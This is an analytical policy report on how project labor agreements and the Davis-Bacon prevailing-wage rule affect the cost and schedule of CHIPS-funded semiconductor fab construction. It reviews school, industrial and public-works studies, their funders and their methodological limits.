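Researchers have studied schools more than any other kind of building, because some districts use PLAs and others do not. The Beacon Hill Institute, a free-market think tank, has published state studies that usually find cost premiums of about 13 to 20 percent. Bachman and Haughton, who were affiliated with the institute, published an early version in 2007. New Jersey's labor department, which had less obvious reason to favor either side, reported in 2010 that PLA schools cost about 20 percent more per square foot.

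These comparisons are reliable only if they adjust well for school type and location. Belman, Ormiston and colleagues (2010), in *Project Labor Agreements' Effect on School Construction Costs in Massachusetts*, collected unusually detailed data on 70 schools, nine of which had PLAs. The PLA schools averaged 172,000 square feet, compared with 118,000 for the rest. All nine had science labs and chillers. A third of them were in Boston, where construction is expensive, compared with only 2 percent of the other schools.

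PLA schools appeared to cost 15 percent more when the researchers adjusted only for floor area. The premium shrank and was no longer significant once they adjusted for other features as well. Ward notes that the researchers had support from a union-funded group, the Center to Protect Workers' Rights.

Waddoups and May (2014) found the same pattern in Ohio for "responsible contractor" policies, which set PLA-like standards for pay and training and in a few districts included actual PLAs. In California, the National University System Institute for Policy Research (2011), in *Measuring the Cost of Project Labor Agreements on School Construction in California*, reported a premium of 13 to 15 percent, which fell sharply once the model included a variable for the Los Angeles school district. About a fifth of that study's funding came from a body of Associated Builders and Contractors, which represents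 open-shop firms, according to PublicCEO, a local government news site.

| Study | Schools (number under the policy) | Premium with few adjustments | After adjusting for location | Backing or publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachman and Haughton, Massachusetts | 126 | 9 to 15% | Not estimated | Authors affiliated with the Beacon Hill Institute |
| New Jersey labor department | 75 | About 20% | Only a north–south split | State government |
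| Belman and colleagues, Massachusetts | 70 (9) | 15% | Not significant | Union-funded group |
| Waddoups and May, Ohio | 319 (63) | 10% | About zero | *Industrial Relations*, an academic journal |
| National University System Institute for Policy Research, California | 551 (65) | 13 to 15% | Less than half as large, not significant | Partly an open-shop contractors' group |

Ormiston and Duncan conclude that the large premiums are mostly a statistical error. Cities use PLAs more often and their schools cost more to build, so a model that doesn't control for location counts the difference as an effect of the PLA. They are probably right about the direction of the error. Their review isn't neutral either. The Foundation for Fair Contracting, a joint labor-management body, published it, and Ormiston helped write the Massachusetts study that it ranks among the best.

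Most of the California PLA schools were in the Los Angeles district, so adjusting for location with a variable for that district absorbs much of the PLA's effect along with the effect of building in Los Angeles, and the data cannot reliably separate the two. Belman and colleagues acknowledged a similar problem in Massachusetts, where PLA schools were so different from the others that it was hard to distinguish the effect of the agreement from the reasons for using it. A 5 percent premium could also easily go undetected among nine schools.

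Ormiston and Duncan also argue that premiums of 15 to 20 percent are implausible, because labor makes up only 23 percent of contractors' costs on average. A PLA would have to nearly double labor costs to raise the total that much, and many of the schools already had to pay prevailing wages. This is a good objection to the claim that PLAs raise costs through wages or work rules. It is weaker against the claim that PLAs discourage bidders, because contractors with fewer rivals can also raise their profit margins.

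A comparison of union and non-union contractors provides some evidence that higher pay doesn't always raise project costs. ENR's *Minnesota School Projects Study Says Unions Increase Safety Without Higher Costs* describes an analysis of 640 school projects around Minneapolis and St. Paul from 2015 to 2017. Union workers earned $33.36 an hour and non-union workers $25.35, yet the researchers found no significant difference in project cost. These were ordinary contracts, so they provide little evidence about the effect of requiring a non-union firm to work under union rules.

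### Do fewer contractors bid?

Philips and Waitzman published the only peer-reviewed study of this question that Ormiston and Duncan could find. They examined 263 construction projects at California community colleges between 2007 and 2016, of which 88 had PLAs, and found no significant difference in the number of bidders. A building trades council in Marin County helped pay for an earlier version of the work.

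The study used the lowest bid to adjust for project size, which is an awkward choice because the lowest bid depends partly on how many firms compete. For 99 projects, the study also had an engineer's advance estimate of the cost, and after adjusting for it found that PLAs had no effect on the lowest bid. But an engineer who knew about the PLA might already have included its cost in the estimate, in which case the adjustment would hide the PLA's effect.

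Other studies disagree about whether PLAs reduce bidding. Belman and two colleagues found that PLAs had no detectable effect on the number of bidders for 164 school projects in San Jose. Researchers from Beacon Hill and the Washington Policy Center, another free-market group, found about 10 percent fewer bids on PLA projects in a sample of 125 projects from Washington State. They did not adjust for the type of project or for whether it was in Seattle.

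The Illinois Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with ties to building unions, found that state building projects with PLAs attracted more bids and cost no more in total than those without. Its study used a much larger set of bids than earlier ones. A PLA has no obvious appeal to bidders in itself, though union firms may be more willing to compete when they know their rivals have to meet the same terms.

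Opponents often prefer to cite individual cases. Three times as many contractors bid on a federal Job Corps training center in New Hampshire after the government dropped the PLA requirement, according to The Truth About PLAs. Associated Builders and Contractors reported in 1995 that the parts of a Buffalo cancer institute project without a PLA drew 21 percent more bids. The New Hampshire case is the better comparison because the project was the same both times, but market conditions can change between rounds of bidding. Campaigners also choose cases that support their position.

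Even if a PLA doesn't change the number of bidders, the owner may still lose the lowest bid, for example if three union firms replace three non-union ones. Philips and Waitzman could not tell union bidders from non-union ones. The research gives little support to the claim that PLAs generally reduce the number of bidders, but it doesn't show whether they drive away the cheapest firms.

### What carries over to a fab

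Refineries and chemical plants resemble fabs more closely than schools or apartments do, because much of the work is specialist piping and electrical installation. McFadden, Santosh and Shetty (2022), in *Quantifying the Value of Union Labor in Construction Projects*, compared 1,550 American projects, mostly in the process industries. They work for Independent Project Analysis (IPA), a consultancy that evaluates projects for their owners. A fund run jointly by the plumbers' and pipefitters' union and an association of mechanical contractors commissioned the study.

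Union workers cost 9.7 percent more per hour than open-shop workers but were 14 percent more productive, and projects with union labor cost 4 percent less in total. All three differences were statistically significant. Higher productivity explains only part of the saving. Paying 9.7 percent more for 14 percent more output lowers labor costs by about 4 percent, but labor is only 25 to 35 percent of a typical project's cost, so the total should fall by little more than 1 percent.

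McFadden and colleagues found that union projects also had lower supervision, engineering and management costs. For every dollar of materials, open-shop projects spent 36 cents on office costs and union projects spent 27 cents. Field costs, which include the construction workers, differed by only 6 cents. Good crews may need less management, but owners who hire union labor may also plan their projects better or build different things, in which case union labor explains less of the difference.

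The study has other limits as evidence about PLAs. It compares union with open-shop labor, and many union projects have no PLA. IPA removes the effects of strikes from its cost data, so the figures omit both what strikes add to costs on union sites and what a PLA's strike ban saves. The median project cost $89 million, less than half a percent of the cost of a $20 billion fab. IPA's March 2026 slides (IPA 2026) appear to cover the same projects, so they add little independent evidence.

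The finding on worker shortages may matter more for fabs than the average saving. Union projects were almost 40 percent less likely to run short of skilled workers, and projects with shortages had cost growth about 10 percentage points higher. Data centers are competing for the same trades, so if a PLA brings in workers who would otherwise go elsewhere, it could save a fab more than it saves a typical chemical plant. Construction Owners' *Pro-Labor Strategy Drives Project Success* (2026) describes a similar argument for large clean-energy projects from the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. Hiring halls can move workers between regions, but they can't produce experienced cleanroom welders on short notice, and several fabs in the same area would draw on the same union members.

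The effect should also depend on how many union contractors a region already has. In 2009 the cost consultants Rider Levett Bucknall estimated that a PLA would raise construction costs for planned Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals by 5 to 9 percent in Denver, New Orleans and Orlando, where unions were weaker than the national average (quoted in City-County Observer's *VA Study on Impacts of Project Labor Agreements*). They thought a PLA might be beneficial in New York City, and The Truth About PLAs' *Independent Study Finds PLAs Increase Construction Costs* describes mixed forecasts for both New York and San Francisco.

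These were professional forecasts, not measurements of finished hospitals. Still, hospitals have complicated mechanical systems and contractors on federal projects already pay prevailing wages, so these hospitals are a more relevant comparison for a fab than apartments are. The forecasts suggest that a PLA would raise costs more in Texas, where building unions are weak, than in New York. Even in Texas, the premium would be smaller if most firms able to install high-purity piping were already union contractors.

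Only a few general contractors can manage a project as large as a fab, with or without a PLA, so an agreement is also unlikely to reduce the number of bidders sharply. It could still discourage non-union subcontractors, which are more numerous and would have to deal with the hiring hall and benefit plans themselves. An owner can reduce this effect by negotiating an agreement that lets firms keep more of their own workers.

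Most of the PLA studies also concern government-imposed agreements, whereas CHIPS applicants could decline one. Ormiston and Duncan argue that Intel and other large companies would not use PLAs on their own projects if the agreements simply added 15 to 20 percent to the cost. That argument is reasonable for those companies' projects, but it doesn't show that PLAs add nothing to costs. An owner may pay a few percent more for a reliable supply of workers, and companies that expected a large premium presumably did not sign.

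If a chipmaker negotiates a PLA voluntarily, a reasonable range for its effect on the cost of constructing the building is from a 4 percent saving to a 9 percent increase. The lower end comes from IPA's result for union labor, and the upper end from the Veterans Affairs forecast for cities with weak unions. Neither figure measures the effect of a PLA on a fab, so the range is a judgment rather than a confidence interval. The effect is probably within a few percent of zero where union firms would have done most of the specialist work anyway.

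Ward's estimated increases of 14.5 percent in construction cost and 21 percent in total development cost are more useful as a warning about mandates. A fab's costs could rise that much if the government imposed an agreement in a region with few union contractors and the owner had to replace most of its planned contractors. The CHIPS program did not do that. Any of these percentages would apply to the cost of the building and of connecting the tools, not to the price of the tools.

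## Do project labor agreements slow construction or speed it up?

Researchers have studied how project labor agreements (PLAs) affect schedules far less than how they affect costs, although a delay can cost a fab's owner more than higher wages. In their 2022 review, Ormiston and Duncan found no research on PLAs and timely completion. The two main results since then conflict. Among small public works in Sacramento County, PLA projects finished about 15 percent sooner, while in the Los Angeles supportive housing program they finished 27 percent later.

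### How an agreement could change the schedule

Opponents argue that negotiating a PLA delays the start of work because the agreement has to be in place before hiring. The City of Sacramento took about a year to reach one, from late 2017 to late 2018, according to *Timely Construction* (Petrucci, Hinkel and Dunn, 2025). That agreement covered all the city's later projects above a set value, so the city did not have to repeat the talks for each one. A fab owner can negotiate during design and permitting, which take more than a year, so the talks would delay groundbreaking only if they started late or broke down.

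Once work begins, union hiring halls can call on neighboring locals to staff a large job. McFadden and colleagues found that about one in seven industrial projects ran short of skilled labor, and that the schedules of those projects slipped 6 percent more than the rest.

Union projects ran short of workers almost 40 percent less often, but avoiding these shortages saves little time on average. If 15 percent of open-shop projects and 9 percent of union projects run short, and the 6 percent delay from a shortage is measured against planned duration, union labor would save 0.36 percent of the schedule, or about four days on a 36-month build. If a shortage were otherwise certain and union labor cut the chance to 60 percent, the average saving would be about 26 days. Some projects would gain much more, because shortages also raised the chance of delays of 25 percent or more.

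Monthly turnover among pipefitters was also a third lower on union projects than on open-shop ones, and the gap widened when labor was scarce. Union projects needed nearly 10 percent fewer workers at their peak, which reduces crowding. Both differences should help during a fab's fit-out, when replacements need training in contamination control and many trades share the same rooms.

Contractors' own accounts agree with this. *The Union Advantage During the Construction Labor Shortage* (Manzo, Petrucci and Bruno, 2022) used surveys of members of the Associated General Contractors of America, a trade association. Union contractors were significantly less likely to report finishing late because of worker shortages, according to the University of Illinois' *Project for Middle Class Renewal report featured in Business Insider* (2022). The surveys did not measure construction times.

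Limits on a firm's own workers could slow construction. On Sacramento projects, a non-union contractor may bring up to eight "core" employees under the school district's agreement and only four under the city's, which also requires them to live in the city. A contractor with a practiced crew of 20 would have to replace at least 12 of them. McFadden and colleagues suspect that subcontracted labor costs less than directly hired labor because subcontractors' crews have often worked together before. If they are right, breaking up a good crew would make the work less efficient, though the loss would be smaller for a firm that was already short of workers.

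A PLA sets common hours for all trades, which keeps one trade from standing idle while it waits for another. Its dispute procedure also covers jurisdictional disputes, in which two unions claim the same task. The Sacramento agreements apply this procedure to the carpenters' union even though it does not belong to the local building trades council. They also require contractors and unions to meet regularly about scheduling and staffing. They contain no penalties for finishing late, because those belong in the construction contracts.

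### Faster public works in Sacramento

Petrucci and colleagues studied 313 projects by cities and school districts in Sacramento County, of which 65 had PLAs. They used payroll records to count the days between the first and last day of work on each site. This is a better measure than whether a project finished on time, because owners and contractors often agree to move the deadline. An earlier Illinois report found that most of a state agency's PLA projects finished early, on schedule or within a month of the estimated date, which is weak evidence of how long the work took.

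The Sacramento City Unified School District required a PLA on projects above $500,000, and the City of Sacramento required one on projects above $1 million, with a few exemptions. Contractors and project managers therefore did not choose whether to use a PLA on these jobs. No other city or school district in the county had such a mandate. California's prevailing-wage law covered every project, just as the federal prevailing-wage rule covers CHIPS construction.

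The main model adjusted for contract value, type of agency, new construction versus repair, buildings versus infrastructure, urban location, and the years work began and ended. Among the 292 completed projects, those with PLAs took 15 to 17 percent less time, depending on the adjustments, a difference of about 27 days.

A second model added the 21 unfinished projects and estimated how quickly projects reached completion. Petrucci and colleagues describe its result as a 43 percent greater likelihood of completion in the following year. That number is a ratio of completion rates, so it greatly overstates the time saved. In this type of model, the ratio of durations depends on the completion-rate ratio and on a shape parameter, which they estimated at 2.85:

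$$\frac{\text{duration with PLA}}{\text{duration without PLA}} = 1.43^{-1/2.85} \approx 0.88$$

PLA projects therefore took about 12 percent less time in the second model, which is close to the first result.

A bigger problem is that the model adjusts for both a project's start year and its end year, which together largely determine how long the project took. This removes part of the outcome that the model should explain. If a PLA pushed a project's completion from December into January, the model would attribute much of the extra time to the later end year. Adjusting for the start year alone would have avoided this, but the published models include both years or neither.

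The model with neither year adjusts only for contract value and gives a reduction of 11 percent, so the finding does not depend entirely on the end-year adjustment. But if PLAs raise prices, contract value overstates the size of PLA projects. A PLA project would then be physically smaller than a non-PLA project with the same price and should take less time to build. If PLAs raised contract prices by 15 percent, correcting for this would cut the 11 percent reduction to about 5 percent. In the full model, the same correction would cut the reduction from 15 percent to between 12 and 13 percent. With no adjustments at all, PLA projects appeared to take longer than non-PLA projects.

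The effect of the agreements is also hard to separate from the effect of the two agencies that required them. All 30 of the school district's completed projects had PLAs, so they can only be compared with projects in other districts, which may plan or inspect work differently. Petrucci and colleagues found no significant difference in duration between non-PLA projects in the city of Sacramento and those elsewhere. That makes a general effect of location less likely, but it does not test whether these two agencies manage projects unusually well. The researchers also cluster their standard errors by city, and all the PLA projects are in one city, so the estimates are probably less precise than they appear.

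The journal *ILR Review* published the study after peer review. Petrucci works for NorCal Construction Industry Compliance, a joint labor-management organization, and the local building trades council helped identify the data.

Petrucci and colleagues could not tell which projects had union contractors. A later analysis by Petrucci and Hinkel, described in *New research shows unionized construction crews are more cost-efficient, on-time* (Williams, 2026), covered 128 larger projects in the same county. The 75 led by union contractors finished about two weeks sooner on average than the rest. After adjustments, the gap was 38 to 60 days, or 14 to 22 percent, according to the Cleveland Building and Construction Trades Council's *Study*. That is about as large as the apparent effect of a PLA. Much of the time saved on PLA projects may therefore come from using union contractors. If so, an owner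 who would hire them anyway gains less by signing an agreement.

### Slower housing in Los Angeles

By contrast, Ward's 2024 update for RAND found that PLA projects took longer in the housing program whose costs he had studied earlier. They took eight months longer than similar projects without a PLA, which averaged 2.5 years, according to the key findings quoted by The Truth About PLAs.

Developers built almost nothing just above the agreement's 65-apartment cutoff, so the comparison depends on how well Ward's model predicts construction times for large buildings from those for smaller ones. Many of these projects were also under way during the pandemic, when longer jobs had more time to run into shortages of materials and workers.

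The quoted findings do not specify what point project time was measured from. If it was measured from when a developer secured funding, the eight months could include permits, financing and the search for a contractor willing to accept the agreement. If it was measured from groundbreaking, the PLA would have had to slow the building work itself, which would be a more serious result for a fab.

### Why both results could be right

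The two studies covered different kinds of projects. Sacramento's PLA contracts were for jobs such as resurfacing a street or building a community center, and the median contract was worth $2.3 million. A 65-unit building in Los Angeles would cost $38 million at the comparison group's average of $585,000 per apartment. The typical Sacramento project had fewer trades to coordinate and took eight months, which left less time for delays to accumulate.

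The studies may also measure time from different starting points. Sacramento's payroll records begin on the first day of work, after the owner has chosen a contractor and the contractor has assembled a crew. If a PLA delayed the start by three months and then shortened site work by one month, the project would look faster in the Sacramento study but slower in any study whose measurements began before the delay.

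Contractors in Sacramento and Los Angeles also had different adjustments to make. Sacramento's public works contractors already follow prevailing-wage rules and have dealt with the school district's PLA since 2005. In Los Angeles, commercial contractors probably replaced residential builders, and they may have had less experience with low-budget apartments. The developers who accepted the Los Angeles agreement were also an unusual group, since many others built smaller projects to avoid it.

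Both findings could therefore be right for their own projects, but neither is conclusive. The Sacramento estimate in particular could shrink considerably with better-chosen adjustments.

### How much time a strike ban can save

A strike ban saves time only if a strike would otherwise have stopped the work. Large strikes are rare in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded 31 stoppages involving at least 1,000 workers in 2024, across all industries. That count omits smaller strikes, which can also delay construction. About 300 concrete-truck drivers around Seattle struck for months in the winter of 2021–22 and held up light-rail construction. A PLA often does not bind the companies that deliver concrete to the site, so it may not prevent that kind of stoppage.

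Neither these figures nor the studies of PLAs show how likely a strike is to delay a particular large project, because McFadden and colleagues removed the effects of strikes from their cost data and Petrucci and colleagues did not record them. To illustrate the possible scale, suppose ten trades work on a 36-month project under separate four-year contracts. Seven or eight of those contracts would expire before the project ended. If one expiry in 20 led to a four-week strike that stopped the whole site, the expected delay would be about a week and a half, or 1 percent of the schedule.

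Like insurance, the strike ban is worth more than this average to an owner who cannot tolerate a long stoppage. But it cannot explain the Sacramento result, because strikes would have had to delay the average non-PLA project by almost a month, on jobs that typically lasted eight months. An open-shop site has even less to gain from the ban, since part of its effect is to remove a risk that comes with union labor, and few open-shop workers belong to a union that could call a strike.

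### What the results would mean for a 36-month build

The studies' percentages apply to a larger project only if the time saved or lost grows in proportion to the length of the job. If a PLA instead saves or adds a roughly fixed amount of time, for instance by speeding up the first round of hiring, the percentage effect would be smaller on a longer job.

| Evidence | If the effect grows with the project | If the effect is a fixed amount |
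|---|---|---|
| Petrucci and colleagues, PLAs on public works | 5 to 6 months shorter | 27 days shorter |
| Ward, PLA on supportive housing | Almost 10 months longer | 8 months longer |
| McFadden and colleagues, union labor on industrial projects | Up to 3 months shorter | Not estimated |

The last row comes from the projects most like fabs, although it concerns union labor and not PLAs. McFadden and colleagues report that union projects had 8 percent less construction schedule slip than open-shop projects. The three-month saving is based on reading this as 8 percent of the planned duration. If they mean the slip itself was 8 percent smaller, a project that would have run six months late would save only two weeks.

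A fab's schedule also depends on work that neither PLA study covers. Faster pipefitting does not start production sooner if the owner is still waiting for a transformer or a lithography machine, but a delay to one specialist crew could hold up hundreds of tools. The Los Angeles result is a poor guide because fabs do not use low-cost residential builders, and a chipmaker can negotiate its own terms. The Sacramento result is also a poor guide because a crew that can resurface a road quickly may have no one qualified to weld high-purity gas lines.

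A reasonable guess is that a chipmaker that chooses a PLA and negotiates it during design would save zero to three months on a 36-month build if the local unions have enough qualified members. If they do not, the project could lose time, because the union hiring hall may fill jobs slowly while the agreement limits how many experienced workers a non-union firm can bring.

Finishing even a month earlier can justify a modest cost premium. A PLA that added 2 percent to the cost of a $5 billion building would add $100 million, which the owner would recover by starting production one month earlier, because a month of idle machines costs about that much once most of them are in place. At the 9 percent premium forecast for hospitals in cities with weak unions, the added cost would be $450 million, and the owner would need to save four and a half months. The evidence from industrial projects does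 not support a saving that large.

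## What did the prevailing-wage rule cost the CHIPS projects?

A chipmaker could take CHIPS money without signing a project labor agreement, but it had to pay prevailing wages on the project. The rule probably added 0 to 3 percent to the total cost of a large fab. That range is an estimate from wage data and officials' descriptions, because no recipient appears to have published what the rule cost it. Back pay for work that crews had finished before the company had an award caused the most trouble.

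### How the rule works

The Department of Labor surveys local pay and publishes an hourly rate for each trade. It sets separate rates for building, residential, highway and heavy construction, and for each locality, normally a county, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Davis-Bacon Act*. Each rate includes a wage and an amount for benefits, and a contractor may pay the benefits amount in cash.

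If most of the surveyed workers in a trade earn the same wage, that becomes the prevailing wage. If no wage has a majority, the Department of Labor now uses one that at least 30 percent of the workers earn, if there is one (Crowell & Moring, *The Department of Labor Revamps the Davis-Bacon Act Regulations After 40 Years*, 2023). Union contracts give many workers identical pay, so the union rate can become the prevailing wage even in a county where most workers in the trade are non-union.

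The rates vary widely. In *The Receipts*, a Roosevelt Institute report, Jones and Peck (2026) give the example of an electrical line worker, whose minimum before benefits is $41.31 an hour in Texas and $70.16 in San Diego. For laborers in parts of Texas, the rate is $7.25, the federal minimum wage. Contractors who already pay more than the published rate have to do the paperwork but owe no extra wages, as do union contractors where the union rate prevails. The wage cost falls mainly on open-shop contractors in places where union pay sets the rate.

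The CHIPS Program Office's *Davis-Bacon and Related Acts and the CHIPS and Science Act* (2025) classifies most fabs as building construction. That category includes tool installation, so the rule also covers the electricians and pipefitters who connect the chipmaking machines. If a project needs a kind of worker not on the published list, the company proposes a rate and waits about 30 days for approval. The rates generally stay fixed for the life of a contract. On a build lasting several years, market wages may overtake them, and the rule then costs less each year.

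Contractors must pay covered workers every week and certify a payroll showing that each worker received the required rate. The company that receives the federal money is responsible for every subcontractor below it. The Department of Energy's *BIL Davis Bacon Act and LCPtracker for NASEO* (2024), a training presentation for state energy offices, tells recipients to review all these payrolls, keep them for three years after the project ends, and interview workers on site.

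### A 1931 law in a chip factory

Mike Schmidt, who directed the CHIPS program office, described applicants' difficulties with the prevailing-wage rule in *An Inside View of the Davis-Bacon Act* (2026), quoted at length in Marginal Revolution's *Rescind Davis Bacon*. Highway contractors know the rule and have payroll systems built for it, but none of the CHIPS applicants had dealt with it before, and neither had most of their contractors. The Labor Department's job categories often didn't match the work of building a fab, so applicants had to go through their construction plans line by line to decide which wage rate applied to each task.

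One company used its own employees for some of the construction, which was much harder to manage than hiring contractors. It had to record every hour an employee spent on covered work, by trade, and keep those hours separate from the hours in the employee's regular fab job. For example, if a technician who earns $45 an hour spends ten hours a week installing pipe, and the local rate for pipefitters is $60, the company owes that technician an extra $150 a week, while a colleague on the same wage who works only on the production machines gets no extra pay.

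The same company paid its employees partly through profit-sharing. The rule guarantees a minimum for each hour of covered work, and profit-sharing is hard to count toward that minimum because it depends on the year's profits. The company would also have had to start paying some workers part of their pay weekly.

Schmidt considered this burden real but manageable for the large recipients, which could buy software and hire consultants. A small supplier has to learn the same rules but spread the cost over a much smaller project.

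### Back pay

Commerce wanted companies to start building before they had an award, so that the country would not lose time. But if a project receives federal money after construction has begun, the wage rule normally applies retroactively to the start of the work.

The office's negotiating strategy made this worse. In the Statecraft interview, Schmidt said Commerce would offer a little money for a company's first fab, which was already under construction, to win commitments to a second and a third. Taking any money for the first fab made the company responsible for all the wages its contractors had paid there.

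According to Schmidt's article, a leading-edge project might have 10,000 to 12,000 construction workers on site at its peak and 30,000 over its life, employed by more than 300 subcontractors. The company could have to trace 20,000 people who had already left, work out what each should have earned and pay the difference. He put the added cost at hundreds of millions of dollars. These are estimates of what the rule could require on a large project, not records of what any company paid.

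The estimate is at least plausible. If $300 million went to 20,000 former workers, each would receive $15,000. A large fab takes 30 million to 40 million work hours, so 30,000 workers would average nearly 1,200 hours each, and the underpayment would be about $13 an hour. That is a big gap for skilled trades in a tight labor market, but it could arise where open-shop contractors offered few benefits and the published rate followed the union contract. In a county where contractors already paid close to the published rate, the bill would be far smaller, although the company would still have to check what workers had been paid.

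Labor Department regulations allow an exception. At the request of the agency providing the money, the department can start the obligation on the date of the award if back pay would cause injustice or undue hardship and there is no evidence that the company intended to seek federal funding when it began. Chipmakers had lobbied openly for subsidies since 2020, so the second condition would have been hard to meet.

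Back pay probably delayed the awards more than it delayed construction. It arises only where construction has already started, and crews can keep working while lawyers dispute past payrolls. The greater risk to schedules is that a company that has seen this happen will wait for its next award before breaking ground. A company can avoid back pay by paying the published rates and keeping certified payrolls from the first day, but it then bears the cost even if it never gets the award.

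### A small part of the fab and a large part of the award

A bill of $300 million is 1.5 percent of the cost of a $20 billion fab, but it is 15 percent of a $2 billion award. Commerce pays only a fraction of the project's cost, while the wage rule covers all of its construction. The part of the award that the rule uses up is

$$\text{share of award lost} = \frac{\text{added cost as a share of the project}}{\text{award as a share of the project}}$$

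Department of Energy data suggest a generous upper estimate of the rule's added cost. Jones and Peck report that workers on the department's Davis-Bacon projects averaged $68.02 an hour with benefits in November 2025, compared with a national average of $49.05 for construction occupations. If the rule caused that entire gap of about $19, it would add about $660 million over 35 million hours of work, or 3.3 percent of the cost of a $20 billion fab.

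| Award for a $20 billion fab | Share lost if the rule costs $300 million | Share lost if it costs $660 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (5%) | 30% | 66% |
| $2 billion (10%) | 15% | 33% |
| $3 billion (15%) | 10% | 22% |

Jones and Peck attribute the gap to Davis-Bacon, but much of it must have other causes. The national average includes house builders and laborers in low-wage regions, while many of the department's early projects were retrofits that employed electricians, plumbers and other highly paid workers. The last column is therefore much too high for a typical site.

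Even so, the table helps explain why a rule with little effect on the cost of a fab could take up so much of the negotiations. A 1.5 percent difference in cost would hardly affect a company's choice between Arizona and Taiwan. But when the company decides whether to accept a grant, it compares the cost of the wage rule with the grant, and it would keep the investment tax credit even if it declined. The largest chipmakers accepted their awards anyway. Schmidt said the industry understood that the wage rule was part of the deal.

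The loss is greater when only a little of an award goes to a nearly finished fab. If $500 million of a $2 billion award went to the first fab and triggered $300 million in back pay, the company would keep $200 million of the $500 million. It would accept only because the award also funded the later fabs.

### The claim about 18 of 20 studies

Defenders of the rule say it does not raise construction costs. Rajesh Nayak, a former assistant secretary of labor now at Harvard Law School, writes that 18 of 20 peer-reviewed studies from 2000 to 2023 found no significant effect. The Illinois Economic Policy Institute (ILEPI) counts 17 of 20, and the University of Oregon's Labor Education and Research Center puts the share at 83 percent for traditional public projects.

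Most of the studies look at schools, highways and municipal buildings under state wage laws. Researchers agree that these laws raise construction workers' pay but disagree about their effect on building costs, according to *Prevailing Wage Regulations and School Construction Costs*, a study of schools in British Columbia. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank allied with labor, points out in a review that contractors can offset higher wages by raising productivity or absorb them by accepting lower profits.

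The count is good evidence against the large increases that some opponents claim, but much weaker evidence that the effect is zero, because a finding of "no significant effect" often means only that the study could not detect a small one. Labor is about 23 percent of construction costs on average, so a 10 percent rise in wages with no gain in productivity would add 2.3 percent to the cost of a school. School costs vary so much between buildings that many studies would miss an increase of that size. If a study's standard error is 4 percentage points, its estimate has to reach about 8 percent to be significant. Most of the 20 studies could therefore miss an effect of 1 to 3 percent, the plausible range for a fab.

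The studies are also not fully independent, because the economists Kevin Duncan and Peter Philips wrote many of them with a small group of frequent co-authors. Duncan also co-wrote a review of the field, Duncan and Ormiston (2017). Their work may well be sound, but studies that use the same methods and data can repeat the same mistakes.

Nayak adds that because labor's share is so low, a small boost in productivity can offset higher wages. But workers would still have to get 10 percent more done per hour to offset a 10 percent raise through productivity alone. He also cites the 4 percent saving that McFadden and colleagues found on union projects, although many contractors comply with Davis-Bacon without using union labor.

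The best-known contrary result comes from subsidized housing. *The Effects of Prevailing Wage Requirements on the Cost of Low-Income Housing* (Dunn, Quigley and Rosenthal, 2005) examined 205 California projects and estimated that prevailing wages raised construction costs by 9 to 37 percent, depending on the method. The top of that range is hard to believe because labor costs would have had to roughly double. An increase near the bottom is credible for apartments because home builders pay much less than the commercial contractors whose wages often set the rate. Jones and Peck cite a far lower estimate for affordable housing, zero to 3.3 percent.

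An older study, *The Effect of the Davis-Bacon Act on Construction Costs in Rural Areas* (Fraundorf, Farrell and Mason, 1984), examined the federal rule itself. It compared 215 new non-residential buildings and found that those under Davis-Bacon cost about 26 percent more. The study is too old to be in the count of 20. It also compared federal buildings with private ones, so the difference includes every other reason federal buildings cost more.

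Neither study closely matches a fab, whose specialist contractors already pay well, and the school and highway studies have the same limit. None of this research covers back pay. An employer gets no extra work from sending a check to someone who left the site two years ago, so the usual reason for expecting little effect on cost, that higher wages can attract better workers, does not apply.

Evidence from states that repealed their own prevailing-wage laws is also inconclusive. The Illinois Policy Institute (2017), a free-market think tank, used data from 1980 to 2000 and linked repeal to a 7.9 percent increase in construction employment. Several states that repealed their laws in those years, such as Arizona and Utah, were growing quickly for other reasons. ILEPI (2023) studied the repeals of 2015 to 2018 and found that total construction hours grew 6 to 9 percent more slowly in the states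 that repealed their laws. It found no evidence that public construction became cheaper.

The Illinois Policy Institute also asks why private builders do not pay prevailing rates voluntarily if higher wages pay for themselves. Some do when they hire union contractors for difficult industrial work, but most do not, which suggests that the higher rates raise the cost of ordinary jobs.

### Repeal or better administration

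The economist Alex Tabarrok, writing in Marginal Revolution, used Schmidt's account to argue for repealing the Davis-Bacon Act. He had thought the act transferred money from taxpayers to construction workers with little harm to efficiency, but Schmidt's description of the paperwork changed his mind. The Labor Department maintains more than 130,000 rates. Tabarrok considered the back pay a pure windfall because the workers had already agreed to their wages and done the job.

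He also argues that companies probably spent as much on compliance as on the extra wages, so each dollar reaching a worker cost two dollars or more. He gives no source for this, and it seems unlikely for the back pay. To match a $300 million wage bill, companies would have to spend $15,000 finding and paying each of 20,000 former workers. Even $1,000 per worker, enough for a couple of days of a payroll clerk's time, comes to only $20 million. Compliance could cost much more relative to the extra wages on sites where pay was already near the published rates, since the company would have to check every worker but would owe little.

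Nayak defends the back pay as a safeguard against companies building at lower wages and collecting the subsidy afterward. He notes that employers often have to find former workers to pay them wages they are owed. The safeguard makes sense for companies that broke ground after the wage condition became law in August 2022, but it makes less sense for TSMC's first Arizona fab, which the company began in 2021, before Congress had written the condition.

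His political argument may matter more to future subsidies. Building unions lobbied for the CHIPS Act, support faster permitting, and defend data centers against local opposition. He warns that Congress could lose some of that support if it removed the wage standards, which is a reason to keep them even if they raise costs modestly.

Betony Jones, who ran the Department of Energy's Office of Energy Jobs, replied to Schmidt that better administration can solve much of the problem. Her department bought a single payroll system and gave it to recipients free. Contractors keep their own payroll software and upload their records each week. The system uses more than 70 automatic checks to compare the records with local rates, and contractors must correct the more serious errors before they can certify the payroll. The department also hired outside reviewers, who examine the records, visit sites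 and follow up on complaints.

Such a system would have spared CHIPS recipients from separately buying software and learning the rules. But the existing system has not handled a project close to the size of a leading-edge fab. By November 2025 it covered 1,051 projects with 4,647 workers and 1.05 million hours of work, according to Jones and Peck. One large fab takes about 30 times as many hours as all of those projects combined.

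The system also leaves the law unchanged. State officials asked whether contractors could show compliance every two weeks or every month, and the Department of Energy said no. It also said that spending the federal money on things other than labor would not avoid the rule. Software can check old payrolls only if the subcontractors kept them in enough detail, and it cannot make profit-sharing fit an hourly minimum.

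Jones and Peck also interviewed more than a dozen people from the private sector, mostly executives at companies in the department's programs. The interviewees said permitting, supply chains and slow government contracting were bigger obstacles than labor standards. This agrees with Schmidt's view that the wages themselves were manageable. However, companies that stayed away because of the conditions would not have been in the programs, and Jones was assessing a policy she had helped run.

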